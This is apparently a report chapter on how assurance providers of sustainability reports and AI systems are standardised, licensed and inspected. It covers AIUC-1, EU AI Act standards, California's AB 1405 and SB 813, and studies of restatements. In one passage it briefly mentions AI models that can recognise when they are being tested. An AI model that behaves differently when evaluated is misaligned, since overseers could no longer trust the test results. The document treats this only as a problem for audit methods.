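Buyers had more influence on AIUC-1. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, says a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed the standard. These leaders buy AI agents for their companies, so they know what they want a certificate to cover. But they represent large businesses and might not think to test how an agent treats a job applicant or a hospital patient.

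AIUC also controls more of the process than a traditional standard-setter. ISO writes a standard, a national accreditation body approves certifiers, and the certifiers carry out the audits. AIUC writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors itself, and links the certificate to insurance. It updates AIUC-1 every quarter, whereas ISO committees usually take years to revise a standard. Quarterly updates suit AI agents, which change quickly, but leave outsiders little time to object to a requirement before it applies.

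AIUC earns more if more companies want its certificate, which could tempt it to make the standard easy to meet. Insurers have the opposite incentive if they have to pay when a certified agent causes harm. The arrangement may therefore work well for losses that insurance covers, such as a customer-service agent promising refunds it shouldn't, and less well for harms that nobody claims for.

Some firms have several roles in these markets. KPMG commented on the AICPA's proposals, sells AI assurance and had its own AI product certified to AIUC-1 in August 2026 after more than 900 technical tests, according to KPMG (2026). A firm that has been through the tests as a client will know their weaknesses, but it may prefer not to discuss them publicly because it also has an interest in the certificate's reputation.

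### European standards and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives standard-setters unusual power. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard that the European Commission has accepted, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that these bodies would do much of the real rule-making. For example, the Act says that a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and CEN and CENELEC have to turn this into a requirement that a company can test its system against.

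In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the bodies' joint AI committee. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society. Membership is only a rough measure of influence, since one expert who drafts the text may have more influence than ten who attend the meetings. But with so few members, civil society groups would struggle to follow every working group.

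The committee couldn't simply adopt ISO 42001. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out that existing international standards concentrate on risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. A bank could manage its own risks well and still use a system that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people, if the refusals cost the bank little.

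For the most general AI models, the EU used a code of practice as an interim measure. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants and finished in July 2025. Developers attended separate workshops, so they had more access than most participants, but they didn't write the final text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies are more willing to sign up to rules they expect to write, and all five later signed the White House accord, under which the companies will develop standards themselves.

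### When developers choose the tests

Before the accord, developers already had a forum for agreeing on standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices, and Meta joined the next year. The accord's six signatories, which include Nvidia and xAI but not Microsoft, will hold their own meetings.

Accounting firms mostly influence how a provider works, including how much evidence it needs, which relationships it must avoid and what its report looks like. If the rules favour these firms, clients may have fewer providers to choose from and pay higher fees. Developers can influence what the provider tests and which results count as acceptable. If they choose badly, even a careful and independent provider may approve a dangerous model.

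Suppose the six companies agree that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete 50 per cent of a set of practice cyberattacks. They know from private tests that their best models complete between 35 and 45 per cent. An auditor could repeat every test, get the same results and correctly report that all six companies meet the standard. If the threshold were 30 per cent, all six would need the extra safeguards. The auditor's independence does not affect this outcome, because the companies chose the threshold before the audit.

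Companies also had some influence over the criteria for sustainability reports. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members are large companies, wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. But defining a tonne of carbon dioxide didn't require confidential data from any one company. Choosing a sensible danger threshold for AI depends on what current models can do and how well the safeguards work, and developers hold much of that information internally.

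The best argument for involving developers is that outsiders working alone might choose tests that every model passes or that measure nothing important, and could publish details that help attackers. Developers' interests also differ. A company with strong security may want a strict security standard because its competitors would find it expensive to meet.

Strict standards can also protect large developers from competition. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 per cent of a large company's $500 million revenue but 40 per cent of a start-up's $5 million. Desai warns that assurance may exclude smaller firms if it is too expensive, and wants requirements to match the risks. The signatories could therefore benefit from lenient thresholds for their own models and from costly procedures that discourage new competitors.

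Government institutes that test models from several developers could reduce this dependence, because they can compare results that the companies would not show each other. The institutes could propose the thresholds, and developers could comment on whether the tests are practical. If developers set the thresholds themselves, they could at least publish their current models' scores at the same time, so outsiders could see whether the thresholds were just above those scores.

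## Licensing, inspecting and penalising providers

A provider can promise to follow a standard and then skip much of the work, and readers of its report will probably never find out. Someone therefore has to check providers and, if necessary, bar them from practising. Financial auditors in most large economies have an overseer with that power. Many sustainability assurance providers never had one, and California has only just passed a law to create one for AI auditors.

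### What oversight adds to a standard

Entry requirements determine who may sell assurance. A regulator might require an exam and years of supervised experience, or only a completed form and a fee. Neither shows how well a provider does its work afterwards.

To judge the provider's work, an inspector has to read the working papers, which record what the provider tested, what it found and how it reached its conclusion. The papers for the food manufacturer should show how the provider learned about the new factory and what it did next. If they contain only the client's spreadsheet and a note saying "agreed", the work was poor, even if the emissions figure happened to be right. The back-checks in Gujarat, by contrast, tested the figures themselves.

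Inspectors can review only a few of a firm's engagements. Suppose they review 5 per cent and recognise 60 per cent of the bad ones they see. A single bad engagement then has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 per cent chance of being discovered. A firm that does ten bad engagements a year has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 per cent chance of being caught within a year and a 78 per cent chance within five. Inspection is therefore much better at catching firms that repeatedly do bad work than a firm that does it once as a favour to an important client.

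Complaints can help detect a one-off lenient report, especially if they come from the provider's own staff. The client that received the report has no reason to complain, and outside readers rarely know enough to do so.

Sanctions range from compulsory training to fines and bans. Providers fear bans most, but a regulator may hesitate to impose one when clients have few other firms to hire. This would be a serious problem for frontier AI, where banning one evaluator could remove much of the available expertise.

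People who suffer a loss may also be able to sue the provider. But in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors generally owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts when buying shares. Providers of sustainability assurance often write similar limits on their liability into their reports. Someone injured by a badly assessed AI model would usually have an even weaker connection to the provider, because they would never have read its report.

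### Who checked the sustainability providers

Regulators inspected the large accounting firms, but mainly for their financial audits. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's audit inspections normally did not cover an auditor's voluntary assurance of a client's emissions. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies' accounts and has no general authority over sustainability reports. American accountants must still undergo peer review, usually every three years, in which another firm examines a sample of their other assurance work.

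Engineering firms and certifiers could seek accreditation as verifiers of greenhouse gas statements. An accreditation body visits their offices, checks the competence of their staff and watches them at work. It can suspend a verifier that falls short. However, the verifier pays the accreditation body, and the detailed findings are usually confidential. EU law allows only one national accreditation body per country and forbids it to make a profit, which prevents verifiers from choosing a lenient one. In the United States, several bodies compete to accredit verifiers.

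Accreditation can give an oversight body the power to suspend assurance providers. In November 2008, the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme for carbon offsets, suspended DNV, then the largest verifier of the scheme's projects, after a spot check at its offices. It suspended SGS's British arm the next year. Both firms were reinstated within about three months, but the suspensions worried their clients. These penalties applied to work on offset projects, whereas a consultancy that assured a company's voluntary sustainability report by its own method, without accreditation, was accountable only to its client and possibly a court.

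### European oversight and the British proposal

The EU's 2022 reporting directive extended the public oversight of statutory auditors to their sustainability work. National authorities must review each firm's quality at least every six years, or more often if the risks justify it, and test a selection of its sustainability files. They can fine a firm, publish a reprimand or ban it from sustainability assurance for up to three years. New auditors need at least eight months of practical training in sustainability assurance to do this work. Those who qualified before 2024 could instead learn it through continuing education.

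Inspectors also had to learn about sustainability. Until the end of 2025, member states could let people inspect sustainability engagements without any experience of sustainability reporting or its assurance. An inspector without that experience could presumably see that a file lacked evidence, but might not realise that a company had used the wrong emissions factor.

Providers from outside the audit profession must follow rules equivalent to those for auditors, and these rules must also cover investigations and penalties. In France, such a provider needs accreditation and is supervised by the Haute autorité de l'audit, which also supervises auditors.

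Britain planned a looser system. From June to September 2025 the government consulted on a voluntary register of sustainability assurance providers, open to any profession. Providers could have worked without registering, but clients and foreign regulators could have used the register to identify those that accepted oversight. A new regulator, which would have replaced the Financial Reporting Council, was to run the register. In January 2026 the government dropped the bill that would have created this regulator, leaving the register without an operator.

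### What inspectors have found

Results from inspections of sustainability engagements are still scarce. The first reports under the EU directive covered 2024, so inspectors could not review the assurance work on them until 2025. There is no long record of failure rates like the one for financial audits.

Inspections of financial audits suggest that inspecting sustainability assurance would uncover many deficiencies. In 2023, the PCAOB concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. The share fell to 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, it was 26 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. The PCAOB picks many of the riskier audits, so these rates overstate how common poor work is, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But these auditors had more licensing, more detailed standards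 and more experience of inspection than most sustainability providers.

### California's register of AI auditors

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

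A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An accountant who checks whether a developer followed its legally required safety procedures would probably need to register. A laboratory that only measures how well a model writes computer viruses might not, because it isn't assessing controls. The law also seems to exclude academics who test a public chatbot on their own initiative, because it defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party.

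Registration is a weak entry test. The auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, and a description of its services and the standards it uses, and pays an annual fee. The law requires no exam or minimum experience, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement by the state. However, auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, and some customers may mistake it for an endorsement.

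The duties after registration are more demanding. An auditor must:

- refuse a client if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count;
- refuse to assess anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client;
- assign people who together have the necessary expertise;
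- tell the client what it could not assess and where its evidence or access had gaps;
- keep its evidence for at least ten years.

The client receives the report, and AB 1405 itself doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

The agency can investigate complaints about registered auditors. It can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspection of working papers, and it sets no fines of its own. It also doesn't specify a penalty for selling audits without registering, so the state would have to rely on other laws.

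Lawsuits may add some pressure. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) repeats a warning that audits could become evidence in cases about harm from AI, and that auditors could be called as expert witnesses or even sued as co-defendants. Lawyers in these cases would have ten years of records to draw on.

### How the bill changed

AB 1405 took more than eighteen months to pass, and the final text differs greatly from the version Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced.

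| | February 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors must register from | 2027 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Audits covered | Independent audits that a state law requires | Same | Audits of controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Same | Banned only while taking part in the audit |
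| Auditing a former employer | No specific rule | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months for individuals who had a material role in what is being audited |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Banned |
| Standards for the work | Generally accepted best practices | Widely recognised standards | Widely recognised standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Licensed accountants | Same rules as others | Same rules as others | Can follow their profession's rules instead of several of the law's |

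The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records that the bill's first version banned auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit. Committee amendments also banned people from auditing a company that had recently employed them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), both bans were meant to prevent collusion.

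Under the final law, an auditor can negotiate for a job with a developer as soon as the audit ends. The law bans job talks during the audit, which prevents an explicit bargain, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of an offer. A developer's former safety engineer must wait a year before auditing the controls they worked on, while a former salesperson can join the audit team immediately.

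Dropping the ban on joining a client can be defended. Like other cooling-off periods, the ban could have left auditors short of staff. The earlier text also had to expressly override California's long-standing law against contracts that stop people from changing jobs. Lawmakers could have restricted the audit firm instead, as the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. The Act lets an auditor become a top financial executive at a listed client, but their former firm can't audit the company if they worked on its audit within the previous year.

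These committee analyses show who objected to the bill as a whole, but they can't show who wanted the bans removed because they predate the final text. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked agreed standards and qualified people. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter from a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, argued that the state was bypassing the international bodies that normally write standards. The group preferred impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves.

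The result matches some of their criticism, which may have influenced it. The start date moved from 2027 to 2029, and auditors must follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That qualification is realistic, but it means an auditor of a new kind of model may not be bound by any technical standard.

### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and report contents if they follow California's accountancy law and the code and assurance standards of the American Institute of CPAs. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

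The board had criticised the 2025 version because it expected inconsistent audits and overlapping regulators, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The exemption deals with the overlap and is close to what the state's accountants wanted in general. In its lobbying leaflet *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), CalCPA, the accountants' society, asks lawmakers to use the profession's existing framework for both sustainability and AI, and not to admit providers that lack comparable rules and oversight. The leaflet doesn't mention AB 1405, so it is weak evidence that the society obtained this clause.

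The case for the exemption is that accountants already face stricter discipline than under the new register, including the possible loss of their licence. Making them follow two sets of independence rules would add cost and perhaps confusion. But the Board of Accountancy's experience is in judging accounting work, and it might struggle to tell whether a firm had properly tested a model's safeguards. The exemption also gives the institute, a private professional body, some control over what the law requires, because it can revise its own code.

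The gap is narrower than it was in sustainability assurance before the EU directive, because every provider of a covered audit will answer to some public body. But two firms that do identical work may still answer to different bodies under different rules. France avoided this problem by putting all providers under one authority.

### A second tier of verifiers

California enacted a companion law, SB 813, at the same time. It creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the state designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable measures and methods. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the required steps on selecting and regulating them. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, procedures and criteria, and report their findings to the legislature.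 Each designated organisation will later submit annual reports.

This bill changed even more than AB 1405. Its 2025 version would have had the attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. That would have given developers strong reasons both to buy certification and to look for a lenient certifier. By 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption.

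The next version replaced the attorney general with a state commission, which would have advised state agencies on AI and designated the verification organisations. A later version, from June 2026, instead had the commission write two levels of standards for AI auditors to apply, one for meeting the law and one for going well beyond it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, and the legislature got two appointments. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. After feedback from unnamed parties, the committee replaced the seat for the head of the Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, with one for a practising accountant.

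The final law has none of those seats because lawmakers dropped the commission and gave its work to the agency. This meets the Chamber's objection only if the agency can recruit enough experts for its working groups. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained instead that Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar but incompatible schemes. A developer with customers in every state could have to pay for several assessments of the same model.

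The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, as of July 2026, California had not enacted any law requiring an AI audit. The committee quoted the trade groups' demand for credentialed, accountable auditors and concluded that the lack of a framework for such auditors was the main obstacle to requiring audits. Opponents had said that the field was too immature for a framework. If lawmakers had accepted both arguments, they could not have started with either the framework or the audits.

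### Virginia, Washington and London

Virginia is moving more cautiously. Its House Bill 797 calls for a study of licensing for those who verify AI systems, which lets the state watch California's experience before committing. But buyers have to judge providers without help in the meantime.

A federal proposal is stricter than California's laws. The Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have a federal centre license verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year. The centre would review the results, publish summaries and be able to revoke licences. Reviewing every audit is realistic when there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas the EU's inspectors have to sample.

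The British government's AI assurance roadmap considers several ways to improve quality without a licensing law:

- **Professional certification or registration** applies to individuals. An assessor shows that they have certain skills and agrees to a code of ethics, and can lose the title for misconduct.
- **Certification of assurance processes** applies to a method, such as a particular way of testing for bias.
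- **Accreditation** applies to the firm. The UK Accreditation Service would check it against a standard, as it does with certifiers.

The roadmap favours starting with individual assessors. It includes plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later lead to certification or registration. This order makes sense, because an accreditation body can't check a firm against a standard that nobody has written. But certified individuals can still work for a firm that pressures them to sign, and a scheme for individuals does little about the firm's fees or its other contracts with the client.

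### When to license

*Going pro?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examines whether AI assurance should become a profession. The case for acting early is strongest where buyers can't judge quality themselves. A hospital that can't tell which of two AI auditors is more thorough will probably choose the cheaper one, and a thorough firm that charges more then has to cut corners or leave the market. A credible licence would let the hospital rule out the worst providers.

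However, the value of a licence depends on what its exam tests. If a state had introduced an exam in 2023 on the best methods of evaluating chatbots, candidates would have learned to write fixed sets of questions and score the answers. They might have learned nothing about models that can recognise when they are being tested, or about agents that work unsupervised for hours. Once thousands of people have paid to qualify in a method, they and their trainers have a reason to defend it.

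Licensing can also exclude people who do good work. Some of the most influential findings about biased algorithms came from academics and journalists whom no company had hired. Requiring an accounting qualification or years at a recognised firm would keep many such people out of paid auditing.

Even a simple register can be expensive for small firms. The Senate Committee on Appropriations reported that the 2025 version of California's scheme would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If the estimate still holds and fees cover all of it, 100 registered auditors would pay an average of $50,000 to $100,000 each, and 500 would pay $10,000 to $20,000. The higher fees would be trivial for a large accounting firm but could take up a third of a two-person consultancy's revenue. The agency could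 avoid this by linking fees to revenue, or the legislature could pay part of the cost.

Rules about conduct should stay valid longer than rules about technique. However AI models change, it will still be wrong in 2035 for an auditor to assess its own work, hide gaps in its evidence or punish a whistleblower. California's register consists mostly of rules about conduct, so the risk of locking in weak methods is fairly low. Its greater weakness is that the agency is likely to learn about poor work only if somebody complains. Enforcement of New York City's law on hiring tools also relied on complaints, and it has been weak.

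Random inspections would address this without anyone having to decide which test is best. Auditors will already have to keep ten years of evidence. An inspector could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the method is new. The state would need inspectors who understand AI, and they would be hard to recruit on public salaries. It could borrow some from universities or government testing institutes, provided they had no ties to the auditor or its client.

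## Were assured sustainability reports more accurate?

An inspector can establish that a provider did its work carefully, but readers mostly want to know whether the published figures are right. Researchers studying this rarely know the true figures, so they have had to use proxies for accuracy, some much better than others.

### What studies measure instead of accuracy

If the food manufacturer emitted 107,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and reported 100,000, its figure is about 7 per cent too low. An ideal study would compare errors like this in reports with and without assurance. It would need an independent measurement of each company's emissions, which almost never exists.

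Many researchers instead score what a report covers. Moroney, Windsor and Aw found in 2012 that large Australian companies with assurance scored higher on an index of environmental disclosure than those without it. Such an index gives points for things such as reporting emissions and explaining the method, so the manufacturer would earn the same points for reporting 100,000 tonnes as for reporting 107,000. *Impact of audit assurance on the quality of sustainability reporting* (Grommes, 2025) used textual analysis to score the 2022 reports of every company in the DAX and MDAX, two German share indices. Software can't tell from a report's wording that a factory is missing from the total.

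Disagreement between ESG ratings is also poor evidence of errors in companies' reports. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon found in 2022 that the ratings of six agencies had an average correlation of 0.54. Much of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same topic differently. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits. They could disagree about the company even if every figure in its report were accurate.

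Investors' trust and a company's cost of capital depend on what people believe about a report, so both can improve even if the figures remain wrong. Researchers have measured accuracy more directly by counting the errors that companies later correct, and by comparing reported emissions with the level expected for a company of that type.

### Why restatements are ambiguous

A restatement is a correction to a figure that a company has already published. More restatements can be a sign of better sustainability reports, whereas in financial reporting a restatement usually reflects badly on the auditor, who should have caught the error the first time.

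Assurance may prevent some errors in a report and make the company more likely to find the remaining ones a year later.

| | Without assurance | With assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 20 | 12 |
| Share of errors found later | One-fifth | Three-quarters |
| Restatements | 4 | 9 |
| Errors nobody finds | 16 | 3 |

The assured reports are better in every way, yet they have more than twice as many restatements. But a researcher can't conclude from the restatement counts alone, 4 and 9, that assurance works. If companies with assurance also found only one-fifth of their errors, 9 restatements would mean that 45 of their 100 reports had been wrong.

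The timing of a restatement matters too. If the manufacturer hires a provider for the first time and then corrects last year's emissions, the provider has probably found an error that nobody had looked for. If the manufacturer makes that correction in the provider's fifth year, the provider missed the error the year before. When a provider catches an error before publication, which is the main purpose of assurance, researchers have no restatement to count.

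Some restatements don't correct an error. ExxonMobil changed how it accounted for greenhouse gases in its 2011 report, which lowered its 2010 figure by 5 per cent. The mining company Rio Tinto, by contrast, checked its data and raised its count for 2012 of new cases of occupational illness from 13 to 15. Studies that combine the two kinds of restatement can't show whether assurance uncovers mistakes.

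### Three studies of restatements

Three research teams have counted restatements in large samples. Brian Ballou, Po-Chang Chen and colleagues used data from KPMG's international surveys of corporate reporting for a 2018 paper, which they summarised in *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices* (Michelon, Patten and Romi, 2018) studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using software to search their reports for words such as "restated" and "corrected". *Restatement of CSR Reports* (Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2020) used a sample of the world's 250 largest companies, and two people read each report.

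| | Ballou and colleagues | Michelon and colleagues | Pinnuck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2,339 from 42 countries | 1,200 from the United States | 779 from 142 very large companies |
| Period | 2011 and 2013 surveys | 2010–2014 | 2006–2013 |
| Reports with assurance | 36% | 24% | 82% |
| Reports with a restatement | 20% | 15% | 37% |
| Restated reports that corrected at least one error | 25% | 66% | 62% |
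| Odds with assurance, relative to odds without | 1.87 for errors | 3.77 for errors | 1.93 for any restatement |

The last row gives odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For example, if 5 of every 100 reports without assurance correct an error, the odds are 5 to 95. Multiplying these odds by 1.87 raises the probability of a correction from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, and by 3.77 to about 17 per cent. All three ratios come from statistical models that adjust for other differences between companies, such as size or industry.

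All three teams found that companies with assurance were more likely to publish restatements, although the strength of the evidence varies. Ballou and colleagues based their result for errors on the roughly 57 reports in their whole sample that corrected errors and nothing else, which were 12 per cent of the restated reports. Pinnuck and colleagues' overall result is only weakly significant, perhaps because only about 140 of the reports in their sample lacked assurance.

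The teams also seem to have drawn the line between errors and changes of method differently. Errors appear in a quarter of the restated reports in one sample and about two-thirds in another, and differences between countries wouldn't easily explain so large a gap. Michelon and colleagues note that they couldn't identify companies that had changed an old figure without disclosing it. If assurance providers persuade companies to disclose changes they would otherwise have made quietly, assurance will appear to uncover more errors than it does.

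Companies have nonetheless published many wrong figures. Pinnuck and colleagues found that a typical restated report changed four figures. The median change was 9.6 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that companies and auditors often treat as material. The share of reports with a restatement rose from 29 per cent in 2006 to 52 per cent in 2013. By comparison, about 3 per cent of the 1,000 largest American companies restated their financial accounts in 2010.

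Some restatements resulted from the assurance provider's work. Givaudan, a Swiss maker of flavours and fragrances, corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide and groundwater in 2015. According to Ballou and colleagues, the company said that EY had found the errors during its assurance work.

In other cases, the assurance provider may have had nothing to do with the correction. Michelon and colleagues found 99 reports that had both assurance and a restatement. In 25 of them, the restated figure was outside the scope of the assurance engagement. The company may have bought assurance and corrected its figures for the same reason, such as a new manager who took the data more seriously.

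### Whether providers use restatements to sell their services

Ballou and colleagues regard restatements as improvements in quality, but Michelon and colleagues argue that assurance providers may encourage restatements in order to persuade clients and the public that sustainability data are unreliable and that assurance is the solution. The client also benefits by looking honest.

Their main evidence is that companies with assurance were more likely to correct trivial errors. The odds of publishing a restatement of less than 5 per cent were 2.8 times as high with assurance as without it. Some corrections were as small as 0.02 per cent, which on a total of 100,000 tonnes is 20 tonnes, too little to matter to readers. Companies also tended to keep their assurance provider after a restatement, whereas companies that restate their financial accounts are more likely to change auditors.

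A provider could also have innocent reasons for correcting small amounts. A company that fixes a spreadsheet for one factory may update every total that depends on it, including those that barely change. A small change to one year's figure can matter if it turns a reported reduction into an increase.

Michelon and colleagues tested whether restatements attract new business and found only partial support for their theory. Providers whose clients had published restatements were more likely to gain clients the following year. But when the researchers separated restatements by type, only changes of method and restatements above 5 per cent had a statistically significant link with new clients. Corrections of errors and restatements of trivial amounts did not, although the researchers had singled out these kinds in their theory. They acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish a sales tactic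 from the normal problems of a young market.

If companies exaggerate their performance and assurance providers stop them, most corrections should make the company look worse. In Pinnuck and colleagues' sample, 56 per cent of corrections did. This real but modest tendency came mainly from social figures, such as accident rates.

When companies corrected errors in their social figures, the odds that the error had made the company look better were about 12 times as high for companies with assurance as for those without. This estimate is based on few cases, since only about 130 of the 1,019 restated figures were social and some of those were restated because the method changed. Michelon and colleagues found no such pattern in the United States, where assurance was equally associated with corrections that made a company look better and corrections that made it look worse.

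Pinnuck and colleagues doubt that companies deliberately misled readers. The errors that made a company look better were no larger than the others, and they were more common at companies with better governance and higher ratings for social performance. These companies may have been improving their data systems and finding old accidents that nobody had recorded.

### Accountants, engineers and consultants

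Studies of restatements disagree on whether accounting firms find more errors than other providers.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballou and colleagues | 530 reports assured by accounting firms, 318 by others | Odds of correcting an error 2.08 times as high with accounting firms; no detectable effect on errors from other providers |
| Michelon and colleagues | 64 reports assured by accounting firms, 226 by consultants | Equally associated with corrected errors; only consultants associated with changes of method and trivial corrections |
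| Pinnuck and colleagues | The four largest accounting firms and all other providers | No difference in the likelihood of a restatement |

*Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, by Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, also favours accountants. In data from 32 countries, they found that companies assured by an accounting firm were more likely to correct errors and change their measures. But they used KPMG's 2011 and 2013 surveys, as Ballou's team had, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

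The sample sizes may explain some of the disagreement. Michelon and colleagues had only 64 reports assured by accounting firms, so they could easily have missed a moderate association with changes of method. Ballou's team had few reports that corrected only errors, so it could have missed an effect of engineers and consultants. Two of the team's four members also hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte, which is a reason to want confirmation from other data, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

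Even a reliable difference in restatements would not settle which reports were more accurate. An accounting firm, used to the formal rules for correcting financial statements, may insist that the client disclose every error it finds, while an engineer who finds the same errors may let the client change the figures without comment. A researcher counting restatements would then conclude that the accountant was better at finding errors, when the two differed only in what they made the client disclose.

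Bentley-Goode and colleagues also compared companies that hired their financial auditor to assure their sustainability reports with companies that hired a different accounting firm. They found little difference in reporting quality, which gives little support to either the fear that doing both jobs makes providers lenient or the claim that it improves the figures.

### Repeated engagements

If assurance improves a company's data, errors should become rarer the longer the company keeps buying assurance. Ballou and colleagues report that accounting firms' clients were less likely to repeat their errors in later years, but found no such effect for clients of other providers.

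Michelon and colleagues found that restatements were more common with assurance, both in the first year and in later years. This finding and that of Ballou's team could both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the earlier example, suppose repeated assurance reduces the number of reports with errors from 12 to 8, and companies still find the errors in three-quarters of them. There would then be 6 restatements instead of 9, still more than the 4 for companies without assurance.

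Michelon and colleagues also tested whether companies with assurance in 2012 made fewer restatements in 2013. A restatement in 2013 usually corrects a figure published in 2012 or earlier, so if assurance in 2012 had prevented errors, there should have been less to correct. After controlling for assurance in 2013, they found no significant difference. Companies tend to buy assurance year after year, so the test had few cases that could separate the effects of the two years, but the result still does not support the claim that assurance prevents errors.

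Many large companies also kept finding new errors or changing their methods. About half of the companies that restated in Pinnuck and colleagues' sample did so in four or more of the eight years. These frequent restaters were more likely to have environmental targets and better governance. Some may have been adding new measures faster than they could build reliable systems for them.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

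There is little evidence on whether reasonable assurance produces more accurate figures than limited assurance, mostly because few companies have bought reasonable assurance. Of the 290 assured reports that Michelon and colleagues examined, 179 had limited assurance, 29 had reasonable assurance, 23 had "moderate" assurance and 59 didn't state a level. Limited and reasonable assurance were both associated with more restatements, while moderate assurance was not.

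The labels for assurance levels weren't consistent enough for a fair comparison. Nearly all the reports with moderate or reasonable assurance came from consultants, and Michelon and colleagues suspect that these engagements often involved about as much work as an accountant's limited assurance. Dow, the American chemical company, told readers that "limited" under one standard was equivalent to "moderate" under another. The reader experiments show that people trust reasonable assurance more, but research on restatements can't yet confirm that this extra trust is justified.

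### How self-selection can mislead

Most of the companies in these studies chose whether to buy assurance. Those that bought it probably differed from the others in ways that also affected their figures, a problem known as self-selection.

Suppose there are 100 companies with good data systems, of which 10 per cent publish an error, and 100 with poor systems, of which 30 per cent do. Assume that assurance has no effect at all. If 70 of the companies with good systems buy it and only 20 of the others do, the results are:

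| | Good systems | Poor systems | Reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With assurance | 70 companies, 7 errors | 20 companies, 6 errors | 13 of 90 (14%) |
| Without assurance | 30 companies, 3 errors | 80 companies, 24 errors | 27 of 110 (25%) |

Self-selection can make assurance appear to reduce errors by about 40 per cent even when it has had no effect. It can also hide a real benefit. If companies buy assurance because they know their data are poor, their reports may still be less accurate than average after the assurance provider has improved them.

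Researchers first try to deal with this by adjusting for differences they can observe, such as size, profit and industry. Michelon and colleagues also paired each of 186 assured reports with a similar unassured one and found the same associations as before. But pairing accounts only for characteristics recorded in a database. Two companies can match on revenue, industry and governance score even if one has modern gas meters and the other relies on a plant manager's memory.

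Michelon and colleagues also tried a two-stage model that first predicts which companies will buy assurance, then uses the prediction to adjust the comparison. Such a model is convincing only if the prediction includes something that affects the decision to buy assurance but is otherwise unrelated to the figures. The researchers included membership of a sustainability index, but companies in these indices may also keep better records, so this only partly solves the problem.

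A researcher could avoid self-selection by deciding at random which companies get assurance, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors to factories. None of the studies of company reports did this. The best alternatives compare figures within the same company or examine what happens when a law makes assurance compulsory.

### Comparing emissions with what a company should emit

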